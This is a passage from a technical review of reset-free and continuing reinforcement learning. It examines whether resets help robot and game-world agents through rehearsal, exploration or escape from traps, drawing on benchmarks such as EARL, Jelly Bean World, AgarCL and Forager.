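Before turning to the benchmark, Sharma and colleagues trained two simulated animals with SAC, the algorithm used in Continual World. They varied the gap between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps and scored each policy over 1,000 steps. Both animals did much worse as resets became rarer.

This is surprising for the cheetah, which only has to run forward on an endless plain and never needs to go back. Sharma and colleagues blame the way SAC learns values. It trains each estimate towards

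r + γQ(next state, next action),

so every estimate relies on the one after it, and in a run of 200,000 steps errors can pass along a very long chain. They broke the chain by training the estimate at every 1,000th step towards r alone, as if the run ended there. The cheetah kept running and got no extra resets, but the change effectively solved its problem.

The change makes little difference to the correct values. With γ = 0.99, a cheetah that earns 1 per step has a value of 100. If one step in 1,000 counts as the last, the average value is 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. The cheetah recovered without extra practice near the start, so forgetting the start can't have been the main reason for its decline.

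The same change did not help the fish, which has to swim to a target. Once the fish arrives, it must leave before it can practise again, and its reward gives it no reason to.

### Learning to undo the task

Forward-backward learning trains two policies that take turns controlling the agent. The forward policy attempts the task and earns the task's reward. After a set number of steps, the backward policy takes over and earns reward for reaching states that resemble the start. The forward policy then tries again, so the agent keeps rehearsing the early situations that a reset would have restored.

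In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues added a safety check to this scheme.

1. The forward policy proposes an action, and the backward policy estimates the value of that action for getting back to the start.
2. If the estimate is too low, the program cancels the action and hands control to the backward policy.
3. Otherwise the forward policy carries on until its time runs out, and then the backward policy tries to return.
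4. If several attempts to return fail in a row, the program asks for a reset by hand.

In a small gridworld with cells the agent could not leave, a stricter threshold in the second step cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a task where a robot pushes a puck, the method used half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward.

In their clearest test of rehearsal, an agent must swing a ball into a cup. One agent had only a forward policy and got no resets. Once it caught the ball, it earned the maximum reward by keeping the ball in the cup, and it never learned to catch a ball hanging below. The forward-backward agent did learn this, also without resets. The first agent wasn't trapped, since it could have tipped the ball out at any time, so the natural explanation is a lack of practice. That doesn't make it a case of forgetting, because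 an agent that catches the ball once, perhaps by luck, may never have learned to catch it reliably.

Alternating between the forward and backward policies can also help by letting the agent practise from gradually harder starting positions. In a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and colleagues had the forward policy pull a peg out of a hole and the backward policy put it back. At first the safety check stopped the forward policy close to the hole, so the peg had only a short way to go back. As insertion improved, the check allowed the peg to move further away. This agent solved the task, but an agent that practised only insertion did not.

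### Six robot tasks with few resets

The EARL benchmark compares forward-backward learning with several alternatives. Plain learning runs SAC with the correction that helped the cheetah. R3L replaces the return to the start with a search for unfamiliar states, and VaPRL uses demonstrations to set practice goals of increasing difficulty. These methods get a reset every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task. For comparison, another SAC agent gets a reset every 200 to 1,000 steps.

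In three of the tasks, the agent earns a reward only in the goal state. In one, a gripper has to carry a mug to one of four places, and in the other two, a robot arm has to close a door or insert a peg. Each agent starts with a few demonstrations in its replay buffer. The policy scores below come from tests of the final policy and have a maximum of 1. The lifetime scores are average rewards per step during training.

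| Training | Mug, policy | Mug, lifetime | Door, policy | Door, lifetime | Peg, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learning | 0.32 | 0.012 | 0.00 | 0.373 | 0.00 |
| Forward-backward | 0.94 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.329 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.369 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.574 | 0.02 |
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

In the mug task, three methods with few resets beat the agent with frequent resets. In peg insertion, the agent with frequent resets succeeded every time, while no method with few resets succeeded more than 2% of the time. The agent with frequent resets also did much better in the other three tasks, which involve a kitchen, a robot hand that lifts a light bulb, and a four-legged robot that walks around a pen. In the light bulb task, for example, it scored 2,029 and R3L, with few resets, scored 729.

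Sharma and colleagues suspect that the agents explored the wrong places. With frequent resets, an agent stays near the starting and goal states. Without frequent resets, the gripper in the mug task drifted into the corners of the table, the peg got stuck around the box with the hole, and the four-legged robot wandered away from its goals.

### When the two evaluations disagree

In the door task, plain learning and forward-backward learning had about the same lifetime score, and the margins of error were much larger than the difference. But the final policy from one method always closed the door, while the final policy from the other never did.

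Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step that a door is closed. If it takes 100 steps to close the door, keeps it closed for 200 and then spends 300 opening it to practise again, it earns an average of 0.33 per step. A robot that closes the door once and then stands still earns almost 1 per step. Standing still is the right behaviour if the robot's only job is to keep the door closed, but the robot may be unable to close the door a second time.

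The two scores can also improve together. VaPRL had both a good final policy for the door and the highest lifetime score. R3L beat plain learning on both scores with the light bulb and the four-legged robot.

Resets complicate continuing evaluation further when rewards after a reset also count. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a one-legged hopping robot this way, using a version of SAC designed for continuing tasks. They reset the robot whenever it fell, and it learned to dive forward, fall and start again. This earned a high average reward because diving is faster than hopping, but the robot earned less total reward between resets than it would have by standing still. It learned to hop properly once they removed a constant reward for staying upright and added a penalty of 500 for falling.

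### Starting from anywhere on the table

Sharma and colleagues also tested three of the mug-task policies from uniformly sampled starting states instead of the usual start. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, the forward-backward policy lost 14.3%, and the VaPRL policy lost 2%.

Frequent resets had given the first policy a lot of practice in a few places. It probably did badly elsewhere because it had never learned what to do there, so the drop is poor evidence of forgetting. The result covers a single task, but it shows that an agent can score well from the usual start and still have large gaps in what it can do.

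### When to turn back

Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, improved on these results by changing when the agent switches between going forward and going back. Their method, RISC, trains an extra network to estimate

F = γⁿ,

where n is the number of steps the agent still needs to reach its current goal. With γ = 0.99, F is 0.61 when the goal is 50 steps away and 0.13 when it is 200 steps away. After a minimum number of steps, the agent turns around with a probability that grows with F and with the time since the last switch. It therefore often turns back before reaching a goal that it already knows how to reach, and spends the time in less familiar places.

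RISC scored 0.42 on peg insertion, where ordinary forward-backward learning had scored 0.00. This is evidence about forgetting because RISC cuts short the practice of familiar skills. If agents on this benchmark failed mainly because they forgot such skills, RISC should have hurt performance. The evidence is indirect, though, because if a skill decayed, F would fall and the agent would start practising it again. Patil and colleagues also report the score of the best policy, which would hide a later decline.

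The replay buffer gives another reason to doubt that forgetting was the main problem. The peg agent trained for 7 million steps with a buffer that could hold 10 million, so the program never discarded anything, including the demonstrations. With a reset every 100,000 steps, the buffer ended up holding about 70 starts, compared with 35,000 for an agent reset every 200 steps. But each update used 256 stored steps, so even the first start came up about 39 times during the last million updates. The agent was therefore still training on the early situations, although they had become a tiny part of its data.

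Patil and colleagues found that how value learning handled a switch from one policy to the other mattered more than when the switch happened. At a switch, the program can either treat the step as the end of the run or include the value of the next state as usual. Forward-backward learning did much better when it included that value.

This seems to contradict the cheetah experiment, in which cutting off the future helped. The difference may be that the cheetah's cuts came on a fixed schedule, while in forward-backward learning the number of switches in any given state depends on what both policies do. For example, if an agent earns 1 per step and a state is worth 100 to it, cutting off the future at one step in 1,000 lowers that value to 91, and cutting it off at one step in 100 lowers it to 50. The forward policy's values could therefore halve just because the backward policy behaved differently.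 On a graph this might look like forgetting, even though the network would be correctly learning a changed target.

### Five tasks where the agent can always recover

The experiments in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* are a better place to look for forgetting, because the replay buffer held only the most recent million of 3 million training steps. Without resets, the buffer lost all experience of the start a third of the way through training. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu trained agents without resets on five tasks: swimming, standing up, reaching for a target, pushing an object, and walking on four legs. They chose and adapted the tasks so that the agent could always recover from a bad position. For example, they made the four-legged robot's legs more flexible so that it could get up after flipping over.

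Each of four standard algorithms ran ten times on each task. All four learned to push an object reasonably well in most runs, but none learned to swim, stand up or walk well in most runs.

To find out how much the missing resets mattered, they repeated the training with random resets at probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per step. Over 3 million steps this gives about 30,000, 3,000 and 300 resets. They took the best of the three results and calculated

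(score with resets − random score) / (score without resets − random score) − 1,

where the random score is that of an agent acting at random. A gain of 100% means that resets doubled the agent's advantage over random behaviour.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Reaching | – | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pushing | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
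| Walking on four legs | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |

Resets helped a lot in three tasks and hardly at all in the other two. The exception was DDPG on reaching, where the gain is meaningless because the agent without resets did worse than a random one. In the two tasks where resets hardly helped, the program moved the target or the object to a new random place every 50 or 100 steps, without moving the robot. This gave the agent new situations even without resets, which may be why it needed them less.

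A reset can raise these scores without improving the policy, because it frees a stuck agent while its reward is being measured. The comparison doesn't show how many resets an agent needs, since the table combines three very different reset rates. If 300 resets worked as well as 30,000, frequent rehearsal would be an unlikely explanation for the higher scores.

Wan and colleagues found that, in the standing-up task, a DDPG agent without resets spent a long time with its torso low and in nearly the same position. It could have got up, but it did not explore enough to find out how. With a reset about every 1,000 steps, the agent escaped from such positions and visited many more states.

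### The swimmer's angle

The swimming robot had the opposite problem. Without resets, a TD3 agent visited a wider range of states than it did with them, but still failed to learn. One of its inputs is the angle of its front segment, which has no upper or lower limit. Within a million steps, this angle drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or about eight full turns. These turns leave the swimmer in the same physical position as before, but its network receives a number it has never received before.

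Resets keep the angle near zero. To test whether this was why they helped, Wan and colleagues trained agents without resets and converted each angle to its equivalent between −π and π. Performance rose by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. These percentages are so high partly because the original agents were barely better than random ones. The improvement was about three quarters of the gain from resets for TD3 and SAC, and more than four times that gain for DDPG. Resets therefore helped these swimmers mostly by keeping their inputs in a familiar range.

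Converting the angles makes old inputs come back, so it could also prevent some forgetting, but forgetting can't easily explain the original failure. A swimmer at −50 radians loses nothing by forgetting how to swim at 0 if it never returns there. It fails because it can't apply what it learned at 0 to its current position.

Difficulty in learning values also affected the results. If rewards average 100 and γ is 0.99, state values are around 10,000. Two states whose values differ by 5 are then hard for a network to tell apart, although only that difference helps it choose an action. Adding 100 to every reward lowered the scores of almost all the agents, with or without resets. Wan and colleagues tried reward centring, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward before the network learns from it. Without resets, centring raised the SAC swimmer's average reward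 over a million steps by 2,273%. Like the corrected angle, it gave the agent no extra practice at the start.

One result does look like forgetting. In half of its runs on the reaching task, DDPG learned a decent policy and then failed catastrophically. Wan and colleagues did not investigate the cause, which could also have been loss of plasticity or runaway value estimates.

### A value network that keeps the robot still

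Farrahi and Mahmood studied why SAC explores poorly without resets. In their version of the reaching task, a robot arm earns 100 points each time it touches a target, which then moves. They compared ten runs in which the arm returned to its starting pose every 50 steps with ten runs without resets. Without resets, the arm often stayed still for long periods or pressed against the limit of its joint.

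The difference was already visible in the first 200,000 steps. The buffer held a million steps, so it had not yet discarded any experience. Many of these agents had also never learned the task, so they had little to forget.

SAC trains its policy to choose actions with high estimated value and adds a bonus for acting randomly. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the bonus and tried three kinds of value network for 50,000 steps. The arm soon stopped reaching targets with an ordinary learning network, and it also stopped with one whose random weights never changed. It kept reaching targets when the network was given new random weights at every step. The arm therefore explored better with a value network that retained nothing than with one that kept what it had learned, which is hard to reconcile with forgetting as the cause of the arm's poor exploration.

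The researchers attribute the problem to the network assigning much higher values to some states than to others, which makes the policy commit to a few actions for too long. They tried several remedies on the arm and on a four-legged robot in a corridor.

- Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the value network, which makes its estimates less extreme. It recovered the performance lost without resets on both tasks.

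- A second remedy changes how strongly SAC rewards random actions. Every 100 steps, the program checks whether the average reward has risen. If it hasn't, the program switches to a fixed bonus for randomness until the reward rises again. This also recovered the lost performance.

- Penalising large movements helped only slightly, so the arm was probably not getting stuck just because it moved too forcefully.

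- Giving the policy and value networks fresh weights every 10,000 or 20,000 steps helped the arm at first, but its performance then levelled off. Worn-out weights are therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, although this test is imperfect because fresh weights also erase useful skills.

The results were more mixed on a real robot arm, which had to point at a ball on a screen to keep it from falling. Adjusting the bonus for randomness worked, but layer normalisation caused emergency stops, and combining the two failed. Each result comes from a single run. Resets were also not always necessary, since SAC learned without them on five other simulated tasks with rare rewards.

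### Resets help a table too

If resets helped only by preventing forgetting, they would not help an agent that cannot suffer interference. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) tested such an agent, although it did so to study the speed of learning. The agent stored its values in a table, which has no shared weights. During training, it moved entirely at random on a grid of 120 by 120 cells, where the goal was 40 steps from the start. At each step, the program returned it to the start with a fixed probability.

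Moderate reset rates made learning faster, partly because resets cut short long walks in the wrong direction, so the agent found the goal more often. But learning sped up by more than the search did. In Q-learning, the reward first raises the value of the cell next to the goal, and later visits pass that value back one cell at a time. Resets remove the longest detours, so the remaining paths carry the value towards the start in fewer episodes. In a second gridworld, with a cliff along one edge, high reset rates slowed the search but still made learning faster.

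The benefit of resets depended on the task. Resets slowed learning on a 60-by-60 grid. Zhou and colleagues also trained a DQN to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Resets helped when the valley had a deep trap on one side and the only reward was at the top. They made no difference in the standard valley, where the car reliably found the top without them.

Exploration was hard for these agents, much as it was for the robots in EARL. The table shows that resets can speed up learning considerably without protecting any old knowledge. It doesn't rule out interference in robots with neural networks, so both effects could be present at once.

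### States with no way out

Wan and colleagues avoided tasks in which the agent could get trapped forever, but real robots face many such traps. Even a small risk per step becomes serious over a long run. An agent with a 0.01% chance of entering a trap at each step has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-step episode safely. Over 100,000 steps without a reset, its chance of avoiding a trap falls to about one in 22,000.

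In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built tasks with an adjustable trap. In one, a robot arm moves an object on a table. As the experimenters shifted the goal closer to the edge, the share of tests that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets, but stayed at zero for agents with resets. Forward-backward learning did not prevent such losses in a navigation task with an inescapable region, because no backward policy can return from that region.

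Each task also has a version in which mistakes can be undone. In the arm task, for example, a tray within the robot's reach catches whatever falls. Shaik and Venkataraman report that no agent got permanently stuck in these versions, and take this as proof that irreversibility caused the failures. The result is partly true by definition, since an object in the tray is always recoverable. Comparing how well agents learned the task in each version would be more informative. Still, an agent whose object lies on the floor may earn no reward for the rest of its life without having forgotten anything.

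One remedy is to let the agent request its own resets, but it then also has to learn when to request them. Wan and colleagues tested this on five running and walking tasks by adding a reset to the available actions. Many agents did about as well as with automatic resets, and a few did better. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse.

### Separating rehearsal from rescue

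Removing resets changes how an agent explores, what range of states it visits and how it learns values. It also removes early situations from the training data, which is the change that could cause forgetting. None of these experiments varies that change alone.

Several of them also lack the earlier good score needed to show that a later bad score reflects forgetting. A peg-insertion score of 0.00 at the end of training could mean that the agent lost the skill or that it never had it. EARL tests the policy from the start every 10,000 steps, so a full record of these scores could show whether performance rose and then fell. Nolle and colleagues had this kind of record for the simulated car, so they could see perpendicular parking get worse while the car practised something else.

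Even if performance rose and then fell, the cause would remain unclear. Two further runs could test whether resets help by making the agent rehearse early skills or by freeing the robot when it gets stuck. In one, the robot would get no resets, but the program would keep mixing the agent's own early experience into its training batches. In the other, the robot would get ordinary resets, but the program would exclude the first few hundred steps after each reset from training. If forgetting is the main problem, the first robot should keep its early skills and the second should lose them. If robots mainly fail because they get stuck, the second should do better. The reaching task in which DDPG collapsed would suit this test because those agents had already learned a working policy that they could lose.

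## Game worlds that never restart

Most of the robots in the last section learned tasks that researchers had designed for episodes but ran with few or no resets. Three game worlds were instead designed without restarts, so the agent has one continuous life and the world never returns to its initial state.

*Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) introduced the oldest of the three worlds, an endless grid scattered with jelly beans, onions and other items. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) turned the online game Agar.io into AgarCL, in which a cell grows by eating and larger cells can eat it. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fast mushroom-picking world built on much the same principles as Jelly Bean World.

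| | Jelly Bean World | AgarCL | Forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Endless grid | Bounded arena | Grid that wraps around at its edges |
| Aim | Collect some items, avoid others | Gain mass by eating | Collect good mushrooms, avoid bad ones |
| What changes | Rewards, on a schedule the agent doesn't see | The agent's size, speed and view, and its rivals | Rewards, and in one version the species |
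| What the agent sees | Nearby cells, plus a scent | A picture of its surroundings | Nearby cells |
| Score | Reward per step over a moving window | Total reward, based on changes in mass | Moving average of reward per step |

No reset returns the agent to early situations for more practice, so it may forget how to handle them. But all three worlds use continuing evaluation, so a lost skill lowers the score only while the agent needs it.

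### Jelly Bean World

The program generates a new patch of 64 by 64 cells whenever the agent nears unexplored ground. Jelly beans tend to grow near bananas, onions grow everywhere, and walls block the agent's path. In the original experiments, the agent could step forward, turn left or turn right, and it could see up to eight cells away. It can smell items from further away than it can see them, but the smells of many items mix together. At each step, a cell's scent is the scent of any item in it, plus 0.4 times the cell's previous scent, plus 0.14 times the sum of its four neighbours' previous scents.

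In the first test, agents earned a point for each jelly bean and lost one for each onion. These rewards stayed the same for 10 million steps. PPO agents with a recurrent network improved for about a million steps, then got worse and ended up collecting nothing. Platanios and colleagues saw some agents in areas they had already picked clean and others turning on the spot.

An agent on bare ground would get no reward even if it could still pick jelly beans, so this decline can look like forgetting on a graph of rewards when the skill is intact. Putting a copy of the agent in a fresh patch would show whether it had kept the skill. The decline doesn't always happen without resets. Tang and colleagues ran DQN in Jelly Bean World for 10 million steps and didn't see it, and their agent nearly matched a program that always heads for the closest jelly bean. Their agent's task was easier, though, because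 items were spread evenly over the grid and it could move in four directions instead of having to turn.

In a second test, the rewards for jelly beans and onions swapped every 100,000 steps. The agents learned each task from scratch after every swap, which suggests that they had forgotten most of what they learned before. Eventually they could learn neither task, which suggests that they had also lost plasticity.

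### A slow value estimate and a fast one

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, designed PT-DQN for worlds like this. It splits the estimate of an action's value into a permanent part P, which changes slowly, and a transient part T, which changes fast:

Q(s, a) = P(s, a) + T(s, a).

The agent chooses actions by the total, Q. Learning then has three parts.

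1. At every step, the program computes the error e = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) and corrects only the transient weights w, by w ← w + α e ∇T(s, a). The transient part therefore learns whatever the permanent part gets wrong.
2. Every k steps, the program moves the permanent weights θ a little towards the total, by θ ← θ + ᾱ [Q(s, a) − P(s, a)] ∇P(s, a), using states and actions stored since the last such update. The rate ᾱ is much smaller than α.
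3. It then shrinks the transient weights, w ← λw, with λ between 0 and 1, and empties the store.

The fixed interval k takes the place of a task boundary, so the method needs no signal when the task changes.

Suppose a red item is worth 2 in one phase and −1 in the next, and a blue item has the opposite values. Anand and Precup prove that, for values stored in a table and tasks drawn at random, the permanent part converges to the average over the tasks, which is 0.5 for both items here. After a swap, an ordinary learner has to change its estimate for red by 3, from 2 to −1, while a transient part that starts at zero has to learn a correction of only 1.5. PT-DQN's permanent part is therefore a good starting point for relearning, but it stores neither skill, because a value of 0.5 for both items doesn't tell the agent which one to collect.

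In the Jelly Bean World experiment, red and blue items grew in separate clusters, and green items, worth 0.1, grew everywhere. Red and blue swapped values every 150,000 steps over a run of 2.1 million steps. The agent was not told about the swaps, and the world never reset. The agent saw an 11-by-11 area and updated its permanent part every 10,000 steps (k), or 15 times in each phase.

Over 30 runs, PT-DQN earned more reward than every other agent tested, even though its two networks together were no larger than DQN's single network. The figures below give only a rough idea of the gaps between agents because they come from the shorter runs that Anand and Precup used to choose settings, with three runs of 1.5 million steps per setting.

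| Agent | Reward per step at its best setting |
|---|---|
| PT-DQN | 0.268 |
| DQN with a head for each task, told the task | 0.247 |
| DQN | 0.192 |
| DQN with a large replay buffer | 0.055 |

The large buffer held 250,000 steps, more than a whole phase, so even at the end of a phase, 40% of its contents came from the previous one, when the rewards were reversed. The ordinary buffer held 8,000 steps and was free of old rewards soon after each swap. Replay did harm here because the old experience contradicted the new.

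The agent with separate heads is more interesting for the study of forgetting. It was always given the task's identity, and training on one task did not change the other's head. Anand and Precup attribute its weaker result to interference in the layers beneath the heads, which kept changing, so that a head no longer matched its inputs when its task came back. They did not directly test a head while its task was inactive. OWL had the same problem when it ran without EWC.

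PT-DQN's advantage also depended on network size. A DQN with twice as many parameters learned slowly at first but caught up with a PT-DQN of equal size, and it showed no decline up to 6 million steps. Extra capacity can't resolve the conflict between the phases, so the larger network may have relearned faster.

Anand and Precup's follow-up, *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gave the permanent and transient parts different features to learn from. They compare the permanent part to a city map and the transient part to a road closure. In a corridor of seven states whose rewards changed every 50 episodes, only this version learned sensible behaviour before the first change, and it readjusted within five episodes of each later change. This small test had known task boundaries, and the researchers picked the features by hand. A version for larger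 problems also beat competing methods on image-based tasks and Craftax-Classic, a survival game.

### AgarCL

In AgarCL, nobody has to schedule the changes, because they follow from play. The agent starts as a cell of mass 25 and gains one unit for each pellet it eats, or the whole mass of any smaller cell. Its speed is

100 / mass^0.439,

so at mass 1,000 it moves about a fifth as fast as at the start. Every cell also loses 0.2% of its mass per second, and at mass 1,000 the agent has to eat two pellets a second just to stay the same size. Its view widens as it grows, so familiar objects shrink on the screen. The agent sees this view as a 128-by-128 image, with separate layers for pellets, viruses, rivals and itself. It picks a direction and can also split in two or eject some of its mass. Viruses break up large cells that run into them.

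If a larger cell eats the agent, the agent comes back at mass 25, but the world carries on and the winner keeps what it ate. This resets only the agent, but it could still have one of the side effects of ordinary resets. An agent that often dies gets plenty of practice as a small cell, while one that survives for a long time gets none and might lose that skill, though nobody has tested this.

The full game has 500 pellets, ten viruses and eight rivals that follow fixed rules. Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC on it for 160 million frames, ten times each, but none learned to play well, so they had no skill to forget. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), a longer preprint of the same paper, lists final scores of 4 for DQN, 8 for PPO and 22 for SAC, against 0.06 for random play. The agents' settings may be partly to blame. The researchers took them from a simpler mini-game because they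 didn't want to tune for one particular length of life. In other tests, PPO often collapsed with settings from a different mini-game.

The mini-games show the effect of resets. In three of them, pellets lie along a square path, and the agent only has to follow it. The table shows the two of these in which the agent starts small, one without the usual steady loss of mass and one with it.

| Square path | DQN | PPO | SAC | Human |
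|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mass loss, with resets | 642 | 605 | 546 | 700 |
| No mass loss, no resets | 619 | 335 | 419 | 700 |
| Mass loss, with resets | 382 | 398 | 285 | 682 |
| Mass loss, no resets | 0 | 0 | 2 | 682 |

Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent that strays from the path soon loses sight of it and can then find it again only by luck. A reset would put it back on the path. Without resets, PPO did far better when the pellets were spread across the arena, where it could usually see some. With mass loss it scored 4,018 there, but halving the number of pellets cut its score to 144.

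### What a frozen policy can show

To test whether AgarCL rewards continued learning, Mohamed and colleagues made the game easier, with 1,024 pellets that grew back five times as fast. PPO learned a reasonable policy in this version. The researchers froze copies of the policy after 32 million and 48 million steps and let them play on without learning. The frozen policies did well at first, but their performance later collapsed.

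The frozen agent's collapse shows that its policy ran into situations it couldn't handle. Forgetting can't be the cause, because the network's weights don't change. Meinert and colleagues, who list ten properties that a lifelong agent should have, point out that an agent can look stable just because it has stopped updating. The rivals don't learn, but they do grow, so the arena may have become more dangerous. A frozen agent could also get stuck in a spot that a learning agent would eventually leave because its weights keep changing. In both cases the agent needs to keep adapting.

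A separate test would have to show whether the learning agent forgets as it adapts. An experimenter could save a copy of the arena at, say, step 32 million, then put a much later version of the agent into it and compare that version with the policy frozen at step 32 million. If the later version did worse, it would have lost some of its earlier ability.

The result also depends on the number of rivals. With four instead of eight, PPO learned to collect pellets and avoid opponents, and Mohamed and colleagues report no collapse when they froze its policy. But in the appendix to *The Cell Must Go On*, with four rivals and 500 pellets, the policy frozen at 32 million steps did collapse. The one frozen at 48 million did not, though the researchers suspect it would have in a longer test. Fewer rivals may therefore delay the collapse without preventing it.

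Continued learning did not guarantee success either. In the easier game with eight rivals, PPO began to decline before 100 million frames. Mohamed and colleagues combined it with each of three methods for countering loss of plasticity. These versions averaged between 2,074 and 4,234 at the end, compared with 763 for plain PPO, but the runs varied too much to rank the three reliably. The gains suggest that loss of plasticity was part of the problem, but none of the agents played well, and they learned very little in the full game.

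This comparison includes no methods for reducing forgetting. Mohamed and colleagues left out EWC, Memory Aware Synapses and a third method because these rely on task boundaries, which AgarCL doesn't have. They mention that CLEAR could run without boundaries but didn't try it. The experiments therefore give almost no evidence of how much protecting old knowledge would help.

### Forager and the limited view

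A practical drawback of Jelly Bean World is that it stores every patch the agent has visited. In a test of 10 million steps, it took 5.7 hours and 13.2 gigabytes of memory, while Forager took about a minute and 0.1 gigabytes. Forager keeps both low by using a fixed-size grid. An agent that walks off one edge comes back on the opposite side, so the world can seem endless to an agent with a small view.

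Tang and colleagues first varied how far a DQN agent could see. Morels, worth 30 points each, grew back slowly on one side of a gap. Oyster mushrooms, worth 1 point, and poisonous mushrooms, worth −1, grew back quickly on the other side. The best plan is to pick oyster mushrooms and cross the gap whenever the morels have grown back.

With a wide view, the agent did this almost perfectly. With a view of 7 by 7 cells, it picked oyster mushrooms and rarely visited the morels. With 5 by 5 or 3 by 3, it couldn't see across the gap and wandered with no obvious purpose. A DQN without memory chooses each action from what it currently sees, so it can't remember that morels grow on the other side. This failure isn't catastrophic forgetting, because later learning didn't cause it.

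### Two patches that swap places

The next experiment comes closer to forgetting. Purple and orange mushrooms grow in two patches, and their values change every 250,000 steps without notice.

| | Top, purple | Top, orange | Bottom, purple | Bottom, orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | +4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Second phase | −14 | −8 | −2 | +4 |

The first phase then returns, and the cycle repeats for 10 million steps. The agent sees 9 by 9 cells and receives its last action and reward. DQN got slightly worse over time and PPO got much worse, a sign of loss of plasticity.

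Tang and colleagues also froze both agents after 5 million steps. By then the agents had been through each phase ten times, but the frozen policies could collect mushrooms well only on the side that had been good when learning stopped. This is the most direct evidence from the three worlds that an agent had lost, or had never kept, a skill that would soon be useful again. DQN's replay buffer held only 1,000 steps, so nothing from the previous phase stayed in training for long. But the phases also conflict, because the agent should eat at the top patch in one phase and leave it in the other.

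Methods that keep a network able to learn helped to varying degrees. Pulling the weights back towards their initial values stopped PPO's decline and improved DQN. PT-DQN gave no significant gain over DQN, despite its success in Jelly Bean World. None of these methods performed nearly as well as a search program given every mushroom's location and value.

Memory helped more. The simplest kind was a trace m of recent rewards, which the agent received as an extra input:

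m ← 0.9m + 0.1r.

After 50 steps, a reward's weight in the trace has fallen to about half a percent of its original value. The trace therefore covers far less time than a phase of 250,000 steps, but one bad purple mushroom at the top patch is enough to identify the phase, and the trace keeps that evidence for a few dozen steps. DQN with the trace performed as well as DQN with the best method against loss of plasticity, and at times matched the search program. PPO with the trace still declined, though much more slowly.

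A recurrent network learns what to remember. Adding one to DQN helped less than the trace did. For PPO, a recurrent layer of 512 units removed the decline and gave the best result of any learning agent, close to that of the search program. But adding memory does not reliably help. In AgarCL's mini-games without resets, a recurrent layer raised one of PPO's scores from 4,018 to 5,329 and lowered another from 5,064 to 4,036.

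Freezing hurt the agents with memory too, so they had also been relying on constant relearning. But when frozen, recurrent PPO and the agents with a trace did better than the others. Their weights probably held more of what both phases require, and the memory helped them use it. This agrees with the results for 3RL, which also used a recurrent summary in place of task labels.

### Many copies at once

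Many experiments speed up training by running copies of the environment in parallel and pooling the experience. Tang and colleagues warn that this can hide the problems that continual learning is supposed to solve. They cite a 2025 paper by Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, which they say found that parallel data collection reduces loss of plasticity.

Parallel copies of an agent could also hide forgetting, because they mix situations that a single copy would encounter one after another. Suppose an agent spends 10,000 steps out of every million in a distant region, all in one visit. In the two-patch experiment, PPO collected 2,048 consecutive steps before each round of updates. With a single copy, only about one batch in 83 would include any steps from the distant region. With 128 copies at unrelated points in their lives, each supplying 16 steps, about 72% of batches would. This regular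 rehearsal could limit forgetting, much as alternating between A and B protected the two-weight model.

This protection fails if all the copies move on together. The Jamesbond agent trained on 32 copies of the game, and its novelty bonus at the opening image still rose, because every copy got further as the agent improved. Swapping the reward in all copies at once would have the same effect.

Parallel training may also explain some encouraging results. Tang and colleagues note that recurrent PPO did well in ForageWorld, a game with food, water and enemies, but that it trained on many copies of the game at once and received information about its own position during training. In their own hardest world, with a single stream, every version of PPO stopped improving early in a run of 10 million steps. The two games differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much the copies contributed.

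### What an average reward leaves out

Average reward depends on how often the task changes as well as on what the agent retains, so it can rank a forgetful agent above one that remembers. Suppose a fully skilled agent earns 1 per step and the task changes every 250,000 steps. One agent forgets everything at each change and earns nothing for 10,000 steps while it relearns, so it averages 0.96. Another keeps every skill but performs each slightly less well, and averages 0.95. If the task changed every 20,000 steps instead, the first agent would average only 0.5.

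The speed of recovery is more informative. If an agent needs as long to master a task the tenth time as it did the first, it has probably kept little. Platanios and colleagues saw this when jelly beans and onions swapped values. But loss of plasticity can also slow recovery. An agent that kept half of a skill but learned at half its original speed would take just as long as it did the first time.

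In Forager's hardest world, some old situations never return. The world has four patches, each with its own species of mushroom. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and is replaced by one with a new colour and different rewards. An agent loses nothing by forgetting an extinct species, but it still needs to find its way between the patches and remember a signal that appears briefly every 100 steps to mark the best patch. The agents scored well below the search programs, but it is unclear from the average reward whether they forgot these skills or never learned them.

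## Proposals for testing an agent over one lifetime

In Forager, the average reward could not show whether an agent had forgotten a skill or had never learned it. Several recent papers propose other ways to test agents over a single lifetime. Two of these proposals could detect forgetting directly, one by comparing an agent with earlier copies of itself and the other by recording its mistakes when something familiar comes back. A third proposal, a stricter rule for choosing an agent's settings, changes which methods look good but still scores them by total reward. Most of the evidence in a 2026 paper that urges companies to let deployed systems keep learning is also based on total reward.

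### Four foundations and their replacements

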